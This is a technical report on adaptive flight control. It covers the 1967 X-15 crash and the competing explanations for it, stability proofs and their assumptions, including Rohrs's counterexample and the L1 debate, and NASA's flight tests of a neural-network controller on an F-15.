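On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force was to fly the third X-15 to about 250,000 feet with several experiments aboard. One was a probe in the right wingtip pod to measure the shock wave ahead of the pod. It had flown before without trouble, but only at lower altitudes. NASA (2015) explains that the probe's off-the-shelf motor contained a high-voltage component that the designers did not know about and that could arc in thin air.

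Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor began to arc, disturbing the airplane's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The electrical noise drove the MH-96's gains down and slowed their recovery. Thompson and Welsh write that this would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, where the airplane handled acceptably even at minimum gain. At altitude, the low gains kept the thrusters that worked from Adams's normal stick switched off for almost the whole time he depended on them.

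Nothing in the cockpit showed that the thrusters had switched off. The control surfaces still worked when this first happened, so Adams would not have felt the loss. Later, the thrusters happened to come back on just before each planned manoeuvre, and the airplane responded when he moved the stick.

At 10:31:28 Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. A few seconds later he switched his main attitude instrument to a precision mode, which engineers had added for the experiments. This changed what the instrument displayed, but nothing on it showed which mode it was in. He then rocked the wings as planned but exceeded the intended bank angles, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At about 10:32:28 he reported that the pitch and roll dampers had disengaged, and he restored them within about five seconds.

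The telemetry received on the ground had become erratic as soon as the arcing began, and one controller noticed that Adams was having trouble with the controls. Ground control still told Adams by radio that his heading was good and he was in "real good shape". According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board later recommended a telemetered heading indicator for the control room.

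At 10:33:05, shortly after the peak of the climb, Adams changed to a separate left-hand stick that worked the thrusters directly. Under the procedure, he was also supposed to disengage the MH-96, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot. His corrections would have suited the instrument's normal mode, but it was in precision mode, and they turned the nose further from the direction of flight. When the nose was 90 degrees off, the airplane entered a spin. Thompson and Welsh put the start of the spin at 240,000 feet, while Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, put it at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

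Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01. About ten seconds after the spin started, a circuit meant to detect a broken yaw gyroscope disconnected a working one because the airplane was turning faster than 20 degrees per second. Meanwhile, the large stick commands and rotation rates masked the signals that normally lowered the gains, and all three gains rose to their maximum.

The airplane came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Adams had a flyable airplane for about seven seconds. Then, as the air thickened, the pitch gain stayed high instead of falling, and the tail began to swing through a total of 20 degrees at its maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every second and a half. The motion pitched the airplane violently and left the tail unable to control roll. At 10:34:54, seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the X-15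 started to break up at roughly 60,000 feet.

Adams could have lowered the gain by hand or switched the MH-96 off. Barshi and colleagues think switching it off when he changed sticks would probably have prevented the oscillation. But Adams had no warning that the controller was at fault, and by the end the accelerations were severe.

The accident board suspected that vertigo had contributed to the accident, and recommended screening future X-15 pilots for it. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the climb or the experiments. They blame the untested motor and the failure of both the airplane's systems and ground control to warn him. They judge that Adams could very likely have recovered the flight if ground control had called off the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction.

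The MH-96 contributed to the accident twice. During the climb, its gains were too low, which disabled the thrusters and helped lead to the spin. Its gain was then too high for the thickening air on the way down, which contributed to the oscillation that broke up the airplane after it had come out of the spin. The argument about adaptation mainly concerns this oscillation.

### Was the adaptation to blame?

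Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, studied the question in simulation. They built a model of the airplane that could move in all directions, using aerodynamic data from flights, wind tunnels and theory, and reconstructed the MH-96 from published descriptions. An automatic outer loop held the planned altitude and speed in place of a pilot. In normal conditions, the simulated airplane's deviations from the plan stayed within about 1% of its peak altitude and 3% of its top speed.

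The three researchers represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right half of the tail, 80 seconds into the flight. The heading drifted to about 15 degrees and paused near that peak, much as it had in the accident. The airplane then left its planned path and dived with a rapid roll, which they identify with the spin. The gain changer's input also oscillated. In *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, Dydek (2007) says that the controller failed to correct the gain because of these oscillations. The three researchers concluded that the failure had changed the airplane too much for the MH-96's adjustments to accommodate.

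They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive design. It had a conventional controller with gains calculated for ten points along the flight path and an adaptive part that allowed for the known limits on how far the surfaces could move. With the same 80% loss, the simulated X-15 completed its flight almost as well as it had without the failure. The paper calls the new design "provably correct" and says that with such controllers, all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe.

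The simulation shows that the new controller can handle one severe failure that the old one cannot, but it is weaker evidence about what happened in 1967. The researchers say that flight-recorded data from the crash were not available, and they took the order of events largely from the radio transcript. But Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the flight in 1970, including the servo position and the pitch gain. It shows noise lowering the pitch gain, which was generally representative of the gains in the other two axes, and they mention no loss of effectiveness on one side of the tail. In the simulation, the 80% loss causes a heading drift because it affects only one side. Thompson and Welsh attribute the later drift in the actual flight to the missing thrusters and a misread display.

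The simulated airplane also never recovered from its spin. In the real flight, the destructive oscillation began after the recovery, so the simulation did not reproduce the most important condition. Dydek and colleagues acknowledge this difference and attribute it to recovery techniques beyond their simulated controller.

The model's description also includes no limit on how fast the tail surfaces could move. It let each surface move up to 30 degrees either way and gave it a very fast response, so a 10-degree movement could take about a hundredth of a second. The real surface, limited to 26 degrees per second, needed nearly four tenths of a second. The new controller, like the model, was designed for limits on position, which need different treatment from limits on rate. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) reviews a group of earlier adaptive designs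 for position limits and notes that none of them dealt with rate saturation. A proof of stability that covers only position limits would not apply to an airplane whose tail surfaces were moving at their maximum speed.

The comparison also cannot show how much adaptation itself helped. The new design measured more of the airplane's motion than the MH-96, allowed for the coupling between pitch, roll and yaw, and corrected persistent errors. The paper gives no run in which the conventional part alone faced the same failure. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later article by the same researchers, is more cautious about what happened. Its abstract describes how the controller and airplane "might have led" to the crash.

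For NASA's 2014 review, Orr, who led the technical work, and colleagues combined reconstructed flight data with analysis and simulation of the MH-96. In a fuller analysis of the final oscillation, published in the *Journal of Aircraft* in 2017, Orr concluded that the structural filters had caused it, not adaptation. The filters' designers had not allowed for rate saturation. The phase lag of the filters was acceptable while the tail could keep up with its commands, but once the tail was moving as fast as it could, the additional lag made the loop unstable.

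### Predicting an oscillation without simulating it

Orr's group studied the oscillation with describing function analysis, a method from the first half of the twentieth century that replaces the nonlinear part of a loop with its response to a sine wave. The gain and phase lag of a rate-limited actuator depend on the wave's amplitude as well as its frequency, whereas those of a linear component depend only on frequency.

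Suppose the command has amplitude A and angular frequency ω (2π times the cycles per second), and the actuator's speed limit is R. When the command is large enough to keep the actuator at full speed, its output is a triangle wave. If the analyst keeps only the sine component at the original frequency, the actuator has

gain = 4R / (πωA) and lag = arccos(πR / (2ωA))

With R = 26, a command of 10 degrees at one cycle per second gives a gain of 0.53 and a lag of about 50 degrees. An oscillation can sustain itself at any amplitude and frequency where the lag around the whole loop is 180 degrees and the overall gain is 1.

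The pitch-rate loop from the start of this report can show how a structural filter changes the result. Let K be 10 per second and the delay τ be 0.1 seconds. Then K·τ is 1.0, well under the limit of 1.57 for small motions. Now give the elevator a rate limit of 26 degrees per second. The response of the pitch rate to the elevator contributes 90 degrees of lag, and the delay and the actuator contribute the rest. Combining the two conditions gives

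sin(ωτ) / (ωτ) = π² / (8Kτ)

The left side cannot exceed 1, so the equation has a solution only if K·τ is more than π²/8, or about 1.23. At or below that value, the loop has no sustained oscillation of this kind.

Suppose the designers add a filter to suppress structural vibration, and its lag is equivalent to another 0.04 seconds of delay. K·τ becomes 1.4. The loop is still stable for small motions, with a gain margin of 1.12, but the equation now has a solution: an oscillation at about one cycle per second, with a commanded amplitude of 8.8 degrees. Oscillations smaller than this die away, and larger ones grow.

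Anyone simulating this loop would find the instability only if they happened to choose a large enough disturbance. The equation gives the threshold directly, along with the changes that would remove the instability. Orr said similarly in NASA's article that designers who relied on simulation alone "may not have found this case". He regretted that engineers had come to see describing functions as a lost art and recommended using them alongside simulation.

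The method ignores all but one frequency in the actuator's motion, so it works only if the rest of the loop filters out the others. It also works only if the analyst includes the rate limit and the filter in the model. Dydek and colleagues' simulation produced an oscillation, but it had no rate limit, so it could not have produced the one that Orr describes.

### One oscillation and several causes

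X-15s without the MH-96 oscillated, which supports Orr's view. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports limit cycles, mainly in roll, with the ordinary stability system at high air pressure. *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting* (Klyde, 2022) applies describing functions to an oscillation during an early landing of the first X-15, which never carried the adaptive controller. So rate limits and high gain could make an X-15 oscillate without adaptation.

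But the adaptive part is hard to clear of blame completely. The gain was at its maximum because the gain changer had failed to reduce it, and Thompson and Welsh found that the same masking of signals had affected earlier flights. They accept that several other factors contributed, and that faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the oscillation, but they write that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved" because it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. Barshi's presentation, to which Orr contributed, also lists the design of the adaptive gain control and the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain among the contributing factors.

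These views conflict less than they appear to. In the example above, the oscillation disappears if the designers either remove the filter, which brings K·τ back to 1.0, or keep it and cut K from 10 to 8, which gives 1.12. Orr's conclusion is right in the sense that a fixed-gain controller with the same high gain and filters would also have been vulnerable. Thompson and Welsh are right that the gain should not have been so high. The evidence for the rate-saturation account is much better than the evidence for an 80% loss of effectiveness, since the flight record shows the tail moving at its maximum speed. But "not causal" is too strong if it means that adaptation made no difference.

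Both research groups had practical reasons to ask whether adaptive control could be made safe. Boeing supported the work of Dydek and colleagues, who were proposing a new adaptive design. NASA ran its review while flight-testing an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. ACGSC, a committee of aerospace control engineers, describes Orr as a flight control specialist on that program. Neither group concluded that engineers should give up adaptation, but they disagreed about where the unintended interaction occurred.

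Dydek and colleagues describe an interaction between an adaptive algorithm and an airplane that had changed beyond what the algorithm could handle. The natural remedy is a better algorithm, with a proof that it stays stable for a stated range of failures. Orr describes an interaction between a filter and an actuator, both required and both working as designed. If Orr is right, a better adaptive law would not necessarily help, and a controller with no adaptation would need the same scrutiny. The requirement should then apply to the assembled loop, including the filters, slack and rate limits of the real airplane. No disturbance the airplane may meet, including recovery from a spin, should be able to start a sustained oscillation at any gain the controller can reach.

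## Stability proofs and the assumptions they rest on

Dydek and colleagues called their replacement for the X-15's controller "provably correct". Such proofs are newer than adaptive control itself. Ioannou and Kokotovic wrote in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign* (1982) that theorists had only recently solved the problem of the stability of adaptive systems from any starting condition, which had been open for almost two decades.

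A stability proof covers every command and every starting condition, which no series of tests can do. But it is a proof about a set of equations, so it applies to the aircraft only if those equations describe the aircraft closely enough.

### The standard proof

Suppose an aircraft's pitch rate y responds to the control signal u according to a first-order equation:

dy/dt = −a·y + b·u

The constants a and b are unknown. The reference model is

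dm/dt = A·(r − m)

where r is the command and A sets how quickly the model responds. The controller is u = h·r − k·y, with a command gain h and a feedback gain k. Putting this into the first equation gives

dy/dt = −(a + b·k)·y + b·h·r

The aircraft matches the model exactly if a + b·k = A and b·h = A. An engineer who doesn't know a and b cannot calculate the ideal gains k and h, but the proof only requires that such gains exist.

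Let e = y − m be the tracking error, and let Δk and Δh be the amounts by which the gains differ from their ideal values. Subtracting the model's equation from the aircraft's gives the error equation:

de/dt = −A·e − b·y·Δk + b·r·Δh

The adaptation law is

dk/dt = γ·e·y and dh/dt = −γ·e·r

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. If the aircraft responds too strongly to a positive command, then e, y and r are all positive, so k rises and h falls.

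The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like stored energy. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the error and both gain errors are zero:

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)·(Δk² + Δh²)

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = e·(−A·e − b·y·Δk + b·r·Δh) + b·Δk·e·y − b·Δh·e·r = −A·e²

This adaptation law is chosen because it makes all the terms with unknown gain errors cancel. V can then never increase, so e, k and h stay within limits set by the starting value of V. Because V also cannot fall below zero, the sum of A·e² over the whole flight is finite. If the command is bounded, e cannot change fast enough to keep returning in ever shorter bursts, so it dies away. But k and h need not reach their ideal values, because V stops falling as soon as e is zero.

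With a = 1, b = 2 and A = 3, the ideal gains are k = 1 and h = 1.5. If the controller starts at k = 0.65 and h = 1.14 with no error, and the adaptation rate γ is 1, V starts at 0.252 and the error can never exceed 0.71. Raising γ to 100 lowers that limit to 0.071, so faster adaptation is better by this measure.

### What the proof takes for granted

The engineer must know the sign of b, because a controller designed for positive b would make every correction in the wrong direction if b were negative. The sign is usually safe to assume on an aircraft, although a wing that twists at high speed can reverse the effect of its aileron. The proof also assumes that a and b are constant, because a change in either one changes the ideal gains and adds terms to dV/dt that do not cancel.

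It allows no persistent disturbance either. If a disturbance d appears on the right-hand side of the aircraft's equation, the result becomes

dV/dt = −A·e² + e·d

When the error is smaller than |d|/A, V can grow, and the error may still stay small because the growth can come from changes in k and h.

The last assumption is about the order of the plant, roughly the number of quantities needed to describe its state. The proof above is for a first-order aircraft in which u acts on the pitch rate with no lag. *Adaptive Control* states the general assumption that the true plant's order is no higher than the design model's. Rohrs (1982), in *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that no such upper limit exists, because real plants always have high-frequency dynamics and small delays that engineers have left out of their models.

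### Rohrs's counterexample

The best-known demonstration of what can go wrong comes from Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Control engineers write linear equations as transfer functions, in which s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The aircraft above, with a = 1 and b = 2, becomes 2/(s + 1). The plant in the counterexample is

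2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer knows about only the first factor. The second is a well-damped lag that passes steady signals unchanged and delays slow ones by about 0.13 seconds.

To find the highest safe gain, hold k fixed. The closed loop's behaviour then depends on the solutions of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0

Disturbances die away only if every solution has a negative real part. For a cubic with positive coefficients, the Routh test reduces this to a single comparison:

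31 · 259 > 229 + 458k, which gives k < 17.03

At k = 17.03 the cubic factors into (s + 31)(s² + 259), so the loop oscillates with constant amplitude at √259, or 16.1, radians per second, which is about two and a half cycles per second.

A fixed controller with the ideal gain of 1 would have a very large gain margin of 17. Without the second factor, the loop is stable for every positive gain. Neither the designer's equations nor the adaptation law puts an upper limit on k.

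#### A constant disturbance

The simplest failure occurs with no command. Let r = 0, so the model's output is also zero, and let a constant disturbance d corrupt the measured output y. The error then equals y, and the adaptation law becomes dk/dt = γ·y². Because y² is never negative, k can rise but never fall.

While k changes slowly, the measurement settles at d/(1 + 2k), and therefore

dk/dt = γ·d² / (1 + 2k)²

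Higher gain reduces the error, which slows the gain's rise but doesn't stop it. Theorists call this parameter drift. Rohrs and colleagues used d = 3.0 and γ = 1. Starting from k = 0.65, by the equation, the gain reaches 17.03 after about 800 seconds. In their simulation of about 1,100 seconds, the output looked settled for a long time before it became unstable.

A disturbance of 3.0 is not small. The authors stress that a smaller one will also cause instability if it persists, but the time needed grows with the inverse square of its size. By the equation above, a disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours. Rohrs's thesis lists the same run with a disturbance of three millionths, which would take some 25 million years. In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thank two colleagues for finding errors in the thesis simulations. The mathematical point still holds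 after the correction, but a tiny constant disturbance is a much weaker practical threat than the thesis suggested.

Oscillating disturbances destabilize the loop faster. With a constant command of 2.0, a disturbance of amplitude 0.5 at 8 radians per second made k drift until the loop became unstable within a run of about 560 seconds. At 16.1 radians per second, a disturbance of the same amplitude destabilized the loop in little more than a minute.

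#### A sinusoidal command

A command can cause trouble without any disturbance. Suppose r is a sine wave of frequency ω. The gains that would make the real plant reproduce the model's response exactly are

h = 3·(259 − ω²)/458 and k = (548 + 28ω²)/458

At 8 radians per second, the gains that remove the error are h = 1.28 and k = 5.1, which are within the stability limit. As ω approaches 16.1, h goes to zero and k goes to 17.03, the stability limit. For a faster command, the gains that remove the error lie beyond the limit, and an adaptation law designed only to remove the error does nothing to keep the gains within it.

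The simulations agree with this, with one complication. A command of 0.3 + 2.0·sin(8t) caused no instability. A command of 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) caused instability within 20 seconds, while the gains were still well inside the range that would be stable if they were fixed. The adaptation had become part of an unstable loop. It multiplies the error by a signal, accumulates the product, and multiplies the total by the signal again. If the error and the signal are sine waves of the same frequency, the total grows steadily, and the adaptation's output is a sine wave of growing amplitude. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite-gain operator because the ratio of output to input has no upper limit. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant inverts this wave, so the feedback reinforces it.

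The 1983 version concluded that engineers could not consider the existing algorithms "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. The 1985 version accepted them where a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net" can guarantee stability.

### Åström's commentary

In a reply printed at the end of the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström welcomed the challenge to "the adaptive establishment" but thought that the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem. In his view, the main difficulty is that the controller adjusts two gains from data that can determine only one.

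A constant command shows why. In steady flight the plant's output is 2h·r/(1 + 2k), so the error is zero whenever

h = k + 0.5

The ideal gains (1, 1.5) lie on this line, and so do the gains (17, 17.5), which are at the edge of instability. The starting values in the simulations, 0.65 and 1.14, lie almost exactly on it too. A constant command gives the controller no information about where on the line the gains should be, so disturbances can push them along it.

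Åström's remedy is persistent excitation, which means using a command varied enough to determine every gain being adjusted. A sine wave can determine two gains. The command must also be slow enough not to excite the unmodelled dynamics, and large enough to outweigh noise and faster inputs. If the ordinary commands are not varied enough, the controller can add test movements of its own or switch the adaptation off, schemes Åström summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data".

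Persistent excitation makes the ideal loop return to equilibrium at a guaranteed rate, which leaves some margin for disturbances and modelling errors, but the proof still depends on all its premises. Rohrs and colleagues warn that this margin may be extremely small. They also note that the commands that caused instability in their simulations pass the usual test for sufficient excitation, so the excitation has to be at low frequencies. In an aircraft, the extra movements this requires disturb the flight, which is an example of Feldbaum's dual-control conflict.

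### Four changes to the adaptation law

Other remedies change the adaptation law. The constant-disturbance example allows a rough comparison of them. The settings below are only illustrative, and all use d = 3.0 and γ = 1.

| Remedy | Change to the law | What happens to k |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Passes 17.03 after about 800 seconds |
| Dead zone | Stop adapting while the error is below 0.5 | Stops at 2.5 |
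| Leakage | Subtract 0.01·k from dk/dt | Settles near 5.75 |
| Projection | Never let k exceed 10 | Stops at 10 |
| Normalisation | Divide dk/dt by 1 + y² | Passes 17.03 about 16 seconds later |

With a dead zone, the proof no longer has to assume that there is no disturbance. If the disturbance never exceeds D, V still falls whenever the error is larger than D/A, so the controller adapts only when the error is above that threshold. The designer has to know D and accept a lasting error of about D/A. In the example, a dead zone narrower than about 0.086 would not stop the drift in time.

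Leakage needs no such figure. It constantly pulls the gains back towards zero, which relaxes the same premise and, within limits, the one about unmodelled dynamics. The drawback is that the controller can lose gains it still needs. In an aircraft that is unstable without feedback, the gain could leak away during a long quiet flight until the nose starts to diverge and the adaptation has to begin again. Even with a perfect model, Ioannou and Kokotovic find a tracking error proportional to the square root of the leakage rate.

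Projection keeps the gains inside a preset range, which limits drift from disturbances or unmodelled dynamics. The range must contain the ideal gains, and every gain in it must be safe on the real aircraft. A limit of 10 is a good choice here only because the Routh test has already placed the stability boundary at 17.03.

Normalisation is meant to handle unmodelled dynamics, whose effects grow with the size of the signals. It slows adaptation when the signals are large, which may be when a damaged aircraft needs to adapt quickly. It does not prevent drift on its own, because a positive update divided by a positive number is still positive. Designers therefore combine it with one of the other changes.

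### How much unmodelled dynamics a proof can tolerate

Ioannou and Kokotovic studied an unstable first-order plant with an extra lag of 0.05 seconds, which a fixed feedback gain stabilises only if it lies between 4 and 16. With no command, the adaptive gain started at 3 and could only rise. When the starting error was 1, the gain rose far enough and the plant settled. When the starting error was 2.4, the plant diverged. It also diverged from a starting error of 1 when they lengthened the lag to 0.07 seconds or raised the adaptation speed from 5 to 30. The extra lag therefore reduced the proof's guarantee from all starting conditions to those close enough to zero. Faster adaptation, an advantage in the ideal proof, made this safe region smaller.

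With a command of 3·sin(10t), the error grew without limit at leakage rates of 0, 0.02 and 0.06, but stayed bounded at 0.08. When the lag was 0.08 seconds, no amount of leakage stabilized the loop, even with a slower command.

Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011), in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, recovered a guarantee for any starting condition by using projection. Earlier proofs had tried to bound the error and the gains together. Projection bounds the gains first, whatever the aircraft does, and the rest of the system can then be treated much like a linear one whose coefficients vary within known limits. When the main plant and the unmodelled part are both first-order, and the control effectiveness b is 1, their condition reduces to

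(largest feedback gain) · g < A

where g is the steady gain of the unmodelled part. With A = 3 and a largest gain of 4, g must be below 0.75. The condition makes sense, because it keeps a signal from growing on its way round the loop through the unmodelled part.

In their equations, however, the control signal reaches the aircraft directly and the unmodelled response is added on top. This form does not cover an actuator that simply lags its command, or Rohrs's plant. Matsutani and colleagues also derive a tolerable time delay, but acknowledge that their condition essentially requires the aircraft to be stable without control. The condition also relies on an approximation of the delay that is accurate only over a certain range of frequencies.

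Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, closed part of this gap for a first-order plant whose control signal passes entirely through the unmodelled part. Their controller adapts only the feedback gain. The plants they cover include Rohrs's, for which their formula gives the same limit of 17.03. If the engineer knows that b is 2 but only that a lies between −1 and 1, the projection limit for k must be between 2 and about 13. That range leaves plenty of room, but calculating its upper end requires knowing about the supposedly unmodelled lag.

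More recent theorems extend the guarantees without removing this difficulty. *Model Reference Adaptive Control with Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (2021) proves bounds that hold under slow changes in the plant, occasional jumps and "small enough" unmodelled dynamics. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) develops a method based on a dead zone for unmodelled dynamics that enter through the same channel as the control signal. It describes its combination of guarantees as "rarely achieved", but they apply only to this special class. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) covers a much wider range of nonlinear plants with random noise, but its bound on the signals still requires the unmodelled part to be smaller than a threshold. That threshold shrinks to zero as the ideal loop damps disturbances more slowly.

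### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control, developed by Naira Hovakimyan, Chengyu Cao and others, is meant to avoid the usual trade-off between fast adaptation and robustness. In *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2011), Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues promise "guaranteed robustness with fast adaptation". In lecture slides, Hovakimyan blames the X-15 crash on a "stable, albeit non-robust" adaptive controller, although Orr's analysis put the fault in the structural filters.

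An L1 adaptive controller predicts the aircraft's response and uses the difference between the predicted and actual responses to update its estimates very quickly. A low-pass filter then removes rapid oscillations from the control signal before it reaches the actuators. "L1" refers to the measure of signal size that designers use to choose the filter. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, from Hovakimyan's research group, says the method separates estimation from control, so adaptation can be as fast as the computer allows while the loop keeps a time-delay margin that does not shrink to zero.

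Ortega and Panteley (2014), in *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control*, argue that the filter makes the adaptation pointless. The first-order case shows the idea. Suppose the aircraft obeys

dy/dt = −A·y + u − p·y

where p is unknown. The ideal control signal, u = p·y, would cancel the unknown part. The L1 controller uses an estimate P and a filter of bandwidth c:

du/dt = −c·(u − P·y)

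The aircraft's own equation says that u − p·y equals dy/dt + A·y. Substituting this gives

du/dt = −c·(dy/dt + A·y) + c·(P − p)·y

The first term is an ordinary proportional-integral controller, which responds to the current error and its accumulated past. Its gains are c and c·A, which the designer knows without knowing p. Only the second term depends on the adaptation, and Ortega and Panteley prove that it goes to zero if the signals stay bounded. They also prove that if the ordinary controller fails to stabilise the plant, so does the L1 controller. An unstable aircraft needs a large c, but a large c makes the controller less robust to delay.

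*L1-Adaptive Control* (2014), by Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and others, is similarly negative, finding that the filter worsens both performance and robustness compared with standard adaptive control. *What is L1 adaptive control* says that filters in adaptive control are not new and that some of the published comparisons are misleading.

Hovakimyan's group rejected the criticisms in published rebuttals. *Voltage Control of DC Islanded Microgrids* (2018), a paper that applies the method to electricity networks, also defends it. It says that the critics misplaced the filter in their analysis and mistook a formula used only to derive theoretical bounds for the controller that engineers build. It concedes that very fast adaptation makes the equations numerically awkward, but disputes the claim that this can't be fixed.

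The objection about the filter's position does not seem to undermine Ortega and Panteley's result, which follows in a few lines from the control law. They also quote a 2011 paper in which Hovakimyan's own group wrote that L1 controllers "approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller". The result covers only linear plants with constant unknown parameters and fully measured states, and engineers can infer little from it about the first moments after damage. For certification, the result may be reassuring, because engineers can calculate gain and phase margins for a controller that behaves almost like a fixed linear one. But most of that controller's robustness would then come from its linear part.

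### Verifying a flight control law by machine

Theorists usually write stability proofs by hand. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, used software to search for one. The controller combined a conventional controller with a neural network meant to cancel the difference between the damaged aircraft and the undamaged one. This design led to the flight control system on NASA's modified F-15. NASA supplied the simulation model.

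Tiwari fixed the form of the Lyapunov function and left its coefficients blank. A program called QEPCAD then looked for coefficients that satisfied the proof's conditions for every possible state. For one axis, let x be the tracking error, I its accumulated value and w the part of the damage that the network fails to cancel. The equations are

dx/dt = −c₁·x − c₂·I + w and dI/dt = x

The chosen form was V = x² + B·I². If B equals c₂, the terms in I cancel and

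dV/dt = −2c₁·x² + 2x·w

V therefore falls whenever the error is larger than |w|/c₁. The program found B = 10 and proved that if |w| never exceeds 1, the error always eventually returns to 1 or less.

The guarantee holds for any type of damage and any network weights, but mainly because it assumes that the network already works as intended. It is also weak, because "always eventually" allows the error to exceed 1 repeatedly and by any amount, provided it falls back to 1 or below each time.

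The published coefficients fit gains of c₁ = 5 and c₂ = 10, but the paper's formulas give 4.95 and 12.25 for the roll axis. With those gains and B = 10, the terms in I do not cancel and the proof fails. Changing B to 12.25 repairs it. The discrepancy is minor, but it matters because a machine-checked proof applies only to the values entered.

Tiwari then tried to drop the assumption about w and show that the error falls below a fixed multiple of w within a finite time. The program found no coefficients that worked, so Tiwari settled for a version that holds only in the limit. A third proof, which included the law that updates the network's weights, showed that the weights stay bounded, but only if the damage and the network's basis functions are constant. Those functions depend on the aircraft's motion, so they would normally change throughout a flight. Tiwari calls this requirement "a strong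 assumption" and could not weaken it.

The study also examined recursive least squares, which two related controllers use to estimate the damaged aircraft's properties. Tiwari constructed a case in which the measurements contain no information about the unknown parameters, so the estimate never improves. With 0.1% random variation in the data, the estimate was still 10% wrong after 10,000 steps. NASA's model of one of the controllers used the method in almost exactly this situation, so the attempt at a proof exposed Åström's problem of poor excitation in a real design. Scaling up the data made the estimates converge faster.

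### What a proof establishes about an aircraft

A stability proof rules out runaway errors and gains for every permitted command and starting condition, but only for the equations it covers. Such a proof would exclude the drift in Rohrs's example, including the version that takes 22 hours to appear, which an ordinary flight test would miss. In that example, however, the standard proof bounded the error at 0.71, yet the simulated loop was unstable. The proof was correct for the plant it described, but that plant did not include the lag.

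Engineers therefore have to show by measurement that the aircraft satisfies the proof's assumptions. They would need figures for actuator lag, computer delay, airframe bending, and the largest gust and sensor bias, across the whole range of speeds and altitudes. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the design models are linear approximations that may hold only near one operating point. Damage makes the task harder, because an adaptive controller is most useful when the aircraft no longer matches the measurements.

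Some assumptions are false for an aircraft in certain conditions. The equations of Matsutani, Hussain, Tiwari and their colleagues contain no limit on how fast a control surface can move, so none of these theorems would have applied to the X-15's final oscillation.

Proving that the tracking error is bounded is also much weaker than proving that the aircraft is safe. In the proof by Hussain and colleagues, if A = 3, γ = 1, a is between −1 and 1, and the command never moves the model's response beyond 2 degrees per second, the guaranteed bound on the tracking error is above 50 degrees per second. The real error would probably be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses this by proving that the aircraft's state always stays inside a chosen safe set. That is closer to what a safety assessment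 needs, though the proof still depends on the equations describing the aircraft.

The most practical use of a proof may be to turn its premises into requirements. For Rohrs's plant, an engineer could require a projection limit of 10 on the feedback gain and a measured lag short enough to keep the stability limit above 10. Both requirements can be checked on the finished aircraft, but a designer who believed that the plant was first-order would not have thought of them.

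## Flight tests of adaptive controllers

A flight test includes the real actuators, the real airframe and often a pilot, so it can reveal dynamics that a stability proof leaves out. But on an aircraft without faults, an adaptive controller has little to adapt to. NASA's flight programmes therefore deliberately degraded the aircraft, for example by locking part of the tail or amplifying a fuselage vibration, and compared flights with adaptation on and off.

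### A neural network on an F-15

In 2006, NASA pilots flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter with a pair of canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing. Its basic controller used dynamic inversion. It calculated, from a simple model of the aircraft, the surface movements that should produce the angular acceleration the pilot's command called for. Separate neural networks for pitch, roll and yaw added corrections and kept learning in flight.

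The networks were simple. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, explains that each output was a weighted sum of the inputs, so changing a weight had much the same effect as changing one of the controller's gains. Each weight w followed the rule

dw/dt = −G·(U·B + L·|U|·w)

U is the error signal, B is the input that the weight multiplies, and G sets the speed of learning. The L term is a form of leakage that acts only while there is an error. NASA also limited the size of the weights and added a dead zone, set at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive, failure-free simulated flight. The design therefore had three of the four remedies for drifting gains described in the previous section.

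In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report two kinds of simulated failure, tested at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The first locked the left half of the horizontal tail at its trim position (where it sits in steady flight), or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Pulling the stick back then moved only the right half, so the aircraft rolled as well as pitched. The second changed the feedback that moves the canards with the angle of attack and keeps this F-15 stable in pitch. Engineers multiplied that feedback by factors from 1 (normal) down to −0.5.

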